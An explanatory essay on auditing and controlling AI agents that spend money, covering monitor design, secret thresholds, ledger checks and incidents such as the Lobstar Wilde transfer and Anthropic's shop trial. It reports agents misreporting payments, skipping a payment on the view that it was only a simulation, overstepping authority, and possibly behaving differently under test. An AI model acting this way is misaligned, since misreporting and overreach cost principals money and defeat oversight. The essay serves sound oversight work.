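Accountants have standard methods for dealing with people who adapt to a check. They test without notice, keep the details of the test secret, and ask someone outside the firm to confirm the facts.

*Unannounced tests* have the most direct support. A firm can plant a fake invoice or a harmless imitation of a scam shop among an agent's normal tasks and see what the agent does. When Wu and colleagues asked agents whether each website was a scam, the agents correctly identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. During ordinary errands, they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of episodes, so an announced test would have made them look much safer than they were. The two figures come from different instructions, so the gap doesn't prove that the agents had recognised each scam when they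 paid. The results also suggest using a second model whose only task is to judge the website before any payment, although the six models wrongly called up to 9% of legitimate sites scams.

The case for *undisclosed thresholds* rests mostly on reasoning. None of these experiments compared agents that knew a monitor's threshold with agents that didn't. The coffee traders' response to the new price rule shows the problem, but it doesn't test whether keeping thresholds undisclosed would solve it.

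A simple calculation indicates what secrecy might be worth. With the fixed threshold above, a supplier can take $10 on every sale. Suppose the firm instead draws a new tolerance for each purchase, anywhere from $0 to $20 with equal probability, and refuses to pay the excess when it flags a price. An overcharge of x dollars passes with probability 1 − x/20, so the supplier's expected gain is

x × (1 − x/20)

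which is never more than $5. The average tolerance is still $10, but the most the supplier can expect has halved. Honest suppliers bear some of the cost. One whose price is $4 above the list would never fail the fixed test, and fails the random one 20% of the time.

A firm should tell an agent its spending rules but not how it will check compliance. An agent can't follow a spending limit it hasn't been given, and in the coffee simulation a plainly stated ban was enough to end the inflated trades. The firm can state in the mandate that payments above the listed price need approval, without disclosing which payments it will examine or how closely.

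*Outside confirmation* in auditing usually means that the auditor writes directly to a bank or customer to check a balance. Li, Acquisti and colleagues provide good evidence for its value. The vending agents made 137 false claims about payments, and checking the bank's ledger would have exposed every one. In 73% of these cases, the agent had consulted the ledger within the previous simulated day, so giving an agent access to the right record is not enough. Something other than the agent has to compare its claims with the ledger, and a short program could do this.

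The agents had no such record for goods. They made 70 false claims about product transfers, and snapshots of stock levels clearly contradicted only 4 of them. The simulator's log exposed the rest. In a real firm, someone with no part in the trade would have to count deliveries to provide the same check.

The auditor's choice of outsider also matters. If asked, the rival roaster would truthfully confirm that it owed $30,000 for coffee. A colluding counterparty can confirm that a transaction happened, but the auditor needs a market price or another buyer to learn whether the deal made sense.

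### From simulated rates to real ones

None of these percentages estimates how often agents misuse money in practice. The rate at which scams deceive agents, for instance, applies only once an agent has reached a scam site:

share of errands that end in a scam payment = share that reach a payment scam × share of those in which the agent pays

Across the six models, agents paid in 28% of payment scams. Wu and colleagues started each agent on the chosen site, so their experiment did not measure how often agents reach scam sites. If one errand in 1,000 reaches such a site, about 2.8 errands in 10,000 would end in a scam payment. If one in 100,000 does, about 2.8 in a million would.

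The results also depend on conditions the researchers chose. Making the target impossible raised average rule-breaking in the portfolio test from 0% to 87.5%, but the test doesn't measure how often real firms set impossible targets. The rebuilt scam sites always displayed a warning sign before payment, and the researchers had to add the decisive one to about half of them. Real sites that hide the problem until after payment could deceive agents more often. There was no comparison with people, so a hurried employee might do worse.

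Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers "are part of the simulation anyway". Such reasoning would make the rates of misconduct measured in simulations too high, but a model that suspects a safety test might behave better than usual, which would make them too low. Telling the agents in ScamWorld that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only one point. Either the agents' beliefs about whether the payments were real hardly mattered, or one sentence wasn't enough to convince them.

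## What has happened where agents handle real money

Cases involving real money can't show how often misuse happens either, because people publish the payments that go wrong and rarely count the rest. The cases are more useful for working out which records survive an incident and which controls would have stopped it.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave a personal AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, also had an account on X. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. On 22 February a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent the user all its Lobstar tokens, about 52.4 million.

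Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash traced the transfer to a crash:

1. A faulty message in the agent's conversation history made the model's provider reject every new request, and the agent stopped for more than six hours.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent's files carried over but its conversation didn't, and the agent had never saved the size of its token holding to a file.
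3. The agent read transcripts of the old conversation and resumed a habit it found there, which was to buy a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens and give them to someone begging online.
4. It bought about $300 worth and only then checked its balance. It took all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, a user on X suggested early on that the agent had instead misread a number, and had sent 52.439 million tokens when it meant to send 52,439, worth about 4 SOL. On either account, it gave away roughly a thousand times what it intended. Pash's explanation fits better because the agent sent its exact balance, which an error of a factor of 1,000 would match only by coincidence.

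The blockchain ledger can't show which explanation is right, because the amount, time and recipient it records are the same in both. The agent's own statement was misleading, since it posted that it had tried to send "four dollars" when the request and the purchase were both around $300. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator needs the log of the balance check.

### What the transfer cost

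The agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, and Pash put it at about $450,000. The OECD's incident database entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) lists $441,000. The recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000.

The three larger figures are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price. The price climbed after the transfer, which is probably why the later figures are higher. Nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at that price, though. New tokens usually trade against a pool of money, and the price falls as sellers add tokens to the pool. Under the most common pricing rule, someone who sells q tokens to a pool that already holds x tokens receives, before fees,

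paper value × x / (x + q)

The recipient got 16% of the $250,000 paper value. If a single pool bought all the tokens, it held only about 10 million tokens and $48,000 before the sale, so no seller could have taken out more than that $48,000.

Pash's out-of-pocket cost was even smaller, about $300, because the other tokens were a gift. By Pash's count, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day because publicity about the mistake brought in trading fees. An accountant would keep those fees separate and value the loss at what the tokens could have sold for, about $40,000.

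| Control | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Daily limit on SOL spent | None, because only about $300 of SOL left the wallet |
| $500 limit on any transfer, in any asset | Prevents it, and still allows the agent's usual gifts |
| Balance check before and after each purchase | Prevents it, by revealing how many tokens the purchase added |
| Second reviewer for large gifts | Prevents it if the reviewer sees the request for 4 SOL |
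| Reconciliation with the blockchain | Detects it, too late to recover anything |

Detection was very fast. People on X noticed the transfer and alerted Pash, much as tips often expose occupational fraud. Only the recipient could have sent the tokens back, so a faster monitor would not have helped with this payment. The wallet software also has to enforce the spending limit, because an agent that loses its record of its balance in a crash can lose a spending rule too.

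A dollar limit requires a reliable price, which a days-old token doesn't have, but a limit on the share of a holding can be applied without one. If the agent could send no more than 1% of any asset at a time, the gift would have been at most 524,000 tokens, worth about $2,500 at the agent's own valuation, which is still too much but far less than it gave away.

The payment would have been difficult to compare with a mandate because accounts of the agent's instructions differ. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash told the agent to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Pash says the instruction was to be itself and have fun. Any gift to a stranger looks improper if the agent was told to make money, but almost none does if it was told to have fun.

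### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic ran the best-documented test of one agent supervising another in a real business. In 2025 it put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first trial, which lasted a month, partly because Claudius sold items below cost (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*).

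Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company upgraded the model and gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval. This was partly to stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free items.

Cash succeeded on that measure. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the full price, whereas a discount gives up only part. Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers and turned down more than 100.

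A monitor that counted only discounts would have reported a large improvement. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, $300 in all. If discounts fell by 80% and refunds tripled, it would give up $340 a month. These amounts are invented because Anthropic published only proportions, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. The firm should track the total it gives up through discounts, refunds and any other means, and match each refund to a sale and a reason, such as a missing delivery.

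Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, the manager. It notes that Cash shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model, as expected from the research on correlated misses. It also suspects that training models to be helpful made them treat customers as friends. The trial can't separate these explanations because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its staff grew tired of haggling. Some of the requests Cash approved were presumably fair, so an 89% approval rate doesn't by itself show that it was careless.

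The controls that worked best in the shop required less judgement. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and showed it what each item in stock had cost. Claudius could collect payment before ordering. It couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person saw every purchase. Anthropic withheld this permission, the most dangerous one, instead of relying on the manager to supervise its use.

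### Commitments that aren't payments

An agent can commit a firm's money without paying anyone that day. One engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for onions. Cash approved the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

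After a report of shoplifting, Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, and a colleague again objected.

A payment limit would have missed both, because neither would have appeared in a payment log until later. A short list of the commitments an agent may make would have stopped them, even if no one had foreseen a problem with onions. They were actually stopped by a tip from a bystander, but most purchasing departments have fewer interested bystanders than an office full of AI researchers who are curious about the shop.

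Another incident concerned the approver's identity. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius later announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff restored Cash to the role. If Mihir had kept it, every later approval would have looked valid in the records. Only an administrator should be able to change who approves payments, and an agent shouldn't accept an unverified claim that the approver has changed.

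### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October Axios article based on unnamed sources, that large US banks have detected outside AI agents working in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the customer.

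This is much weaker evidence than the two earlier cases. The report doesn't identify a particular transaction, the number of incidents or any loss. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, although Mills's sources say it has begun to block outside agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them too.

Banks may also be unable to tell when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep no more than $2,000 in a current account, and the agent moves $500 to savings a week later. The bank sees a valid login and a transfer, just as it would if the agent had moved the money on its own initiative. Bank sources told Mills that they often can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so describing activity as "independent of user instructions" is partly a guess. The proof is in the customer's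 conversation with the agent, which the bank doesn't have.

Accountants would recognise the underlying fault as a shared password. When two parties use one login, an auditor cannot establish which of them acted. If each agent had its own credential, the bank could at least separate the agent's actions from the customer's, and could revoke the agent's access without locking out the customer. Most banks have authorised read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money, or are moving towards it. Read-only access would prevent unauthorised transfers by any agent that used it, but not by an agent that still had the customer's password.

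Banks' existing fraud monitors offer little help. Two industry leaders say in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) that banks didn't build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. The monitors would miss bad payments and raise false alarms. For example, a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of a person using the website, looks like an attack but is routine for an agent.

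### The six banks' warning

In September 2026 Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank issued a joint report on shopping agents. The banks wrote that customers worry agents may "buy the wrong thing or spend too much" or lose money to scams, and that customers don't know who would protect them. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, also lists the risks that agents may ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or steer customers to payment methods with weaker protection.

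The banks' report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, also warns that merchants could face a surge of disputed charges, according to a Russian-language article by Darth Sahara (2026), *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*.

The report is a forecast by interested parties, not a record of losses. Card issuers have a commercial reason to dislike agents that steer customers away from cards, though customers do lose protection when they can't dispute a payment. The report's most useful proposal for an auditor is a record that runs from the customer's request to the payment. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes this as an auditable account of what the customer asked the agent to do. Such a record would supply what the banks in Mills's report lacked.

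### Know-your-agent checks

Pizzolato notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) that payment companies hadn't waited for the banks' principles. Their main new control is the know-your-agent check, which verifies an agent's identity and its authority to pay, much as banks verify new customers. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots.

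In the first arrangement, an agent pays a business's approved invoices. The supplier's platform, Billtrust, uses a Visa protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and the buyer's platform, BILL, then completes the payment. This keeps much of the traditional process. The invoice exists before the money moves, so the buyer can still match it with an order and a delivery count.

The second involves Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, and Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. A Kinexys agent checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. It then executed each trade, sent it to a person or refused it.

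Seymour Cash also reviewed another agent's requests, but the Kinexys arrangement divides duties better. Its reviewer belongs to a different institution and compares each request with limits set in advance instead of judging whether a customer deserves kindness. So far the test has covered only one pair of agents. Daly gives no error rates for either pilot, so neither can yet be compared with the monitors tested on simulated payments.

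Card networks are building similar checks. Mastercard reports that in early Australian transactions, including a hotel booking with a Westpac credit card, the card issuer, the merchant and the merchant's bank could all see that an agent had paid. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol.

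These checks should reduce false alarms, because a bank that recognises an agent needn't treat its 3 a.m. purchase as an attack. They would also make impostors easier to catch, but they would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, since the right agent sent the tokens from the right wallet. An agent that logs in with a customer's password may never identify itself, so banks would have to block such logins for the checks to work.

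### What the principal wanted

A firm or bank can prove what an agent paid without proving that the principal wanted the payment. Each kind of evidence only partly establishes whether the principal wanted it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Amount, time and recipient | Whether the customer or an agent acted |
| Know-your-agent check | Which agent acted, and for whom | Whether it was allowed to make this payment |
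| Signed mandate | The limits the principal approved | Whether the principal wanted this purchase within those limits |
| Original request | The principal's words | What an ambiguous request meant |

Suppose a customer asks an agent on a Thursday to book a hotel "next weekend" for under $400. The agent books a non-refundable $380 room for two days later, but the customer meant the following weekend. The payment record and the agent's identity are valid, and the price is within budget. If the customer signed a mandate that listed the dates, they approved the wrong dates. If the mandate listed only the town and the budget, the dispute is over what "next weekend" meant.

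Mastercard says its Verifiable Intent system, which records what a customer authorised, lets the parties to a dispute check the details of a transaction without seeing unrelated personal data. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, calls for cryptographic proof of a person's authorisation and its limits. Cryptography can show that nobody altered the request or the limits, but not what the customer meant by a phrase like "next weekend".

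More detailed mandates would prevent some disputes, but a customer who has to approve every date, fee and seller gains little from using an agent. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) recommends designing interfaces that help people state their goals clearly. In the hotel case, one question about the dates would have been enough.

Customers also change their minds. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical standards body for card payments, has drafted a framework that focuses on cases where "intent needs to be managed over time". A customer who signs a mandate in March for a purchase in June needs a reliable way to cancel it in May, and an investigator needs to know exactly when the cancellation took effect.

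Some customers who regret a purchase will falsely blame the agent, and a merchant with only a payment record can't disprove it. A record of the customer's original request therefore protects the merchant as well as the customer, provided that neither can edit it.

Disputes of this kind could soon be common. An industry expert quoted by Payments Dive says people use agents mainly for repeat, low-value purchases, but this may be changing. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta said in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. For purchases of that size, a review costing FinCEN's figure of $16.33 pays for itself if more than about 8% of the reviewed purchases are improper and the buyer can recover the full price.

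### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. If an agent counts as such a person, a consumer who gave it a password may have to bear the loss even when the agent ignored the consumer's instructions.

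The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that payments by agents may expose new gaps in the Act. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that runs a global system of company identifiers, holds that agents don't fundamentally challenge existing legal principles. Both can be right. People have long been answerable for those they authorise to act for them, but the Act's test is whether the consumer handed over access, and an agent that was given access can still disobey the consumer's instructions.

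PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents and whether lenders were acting unfairly. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability in Britain as unresolved. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms there, opened a review of AI in retail finance in January 2026, and Parliament's Treasury Committee has called on it to provide comprehensive guidance on AI and consumer protection.

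### Official guidance on dividing duties

Firms have less official help in deciding internally which duties one agent may combine. The revised US guidance on managing models leaves out agentic AI. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, tells financial institutions to assess for themselves whether their existing compliance frameworks, including governance and oversight, are strong enough.

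Older guidance applies only partly to agents. The New Zealand Serious Fraud Office's rule that the same employee may not make, approve and reconcile card payments is easy to apply to a single agent's permissions. But the rule was written for employees, who are plainly separate people, and two agents may not be as separate. Claudius and Seymour Cash had different roles and would have satisfied a rule that required only a second approver. A firm that adapts the rule for agents should also require the approver to work from evidence the paying agent didn't supply, and should test the approver with requests it ought to refuse.
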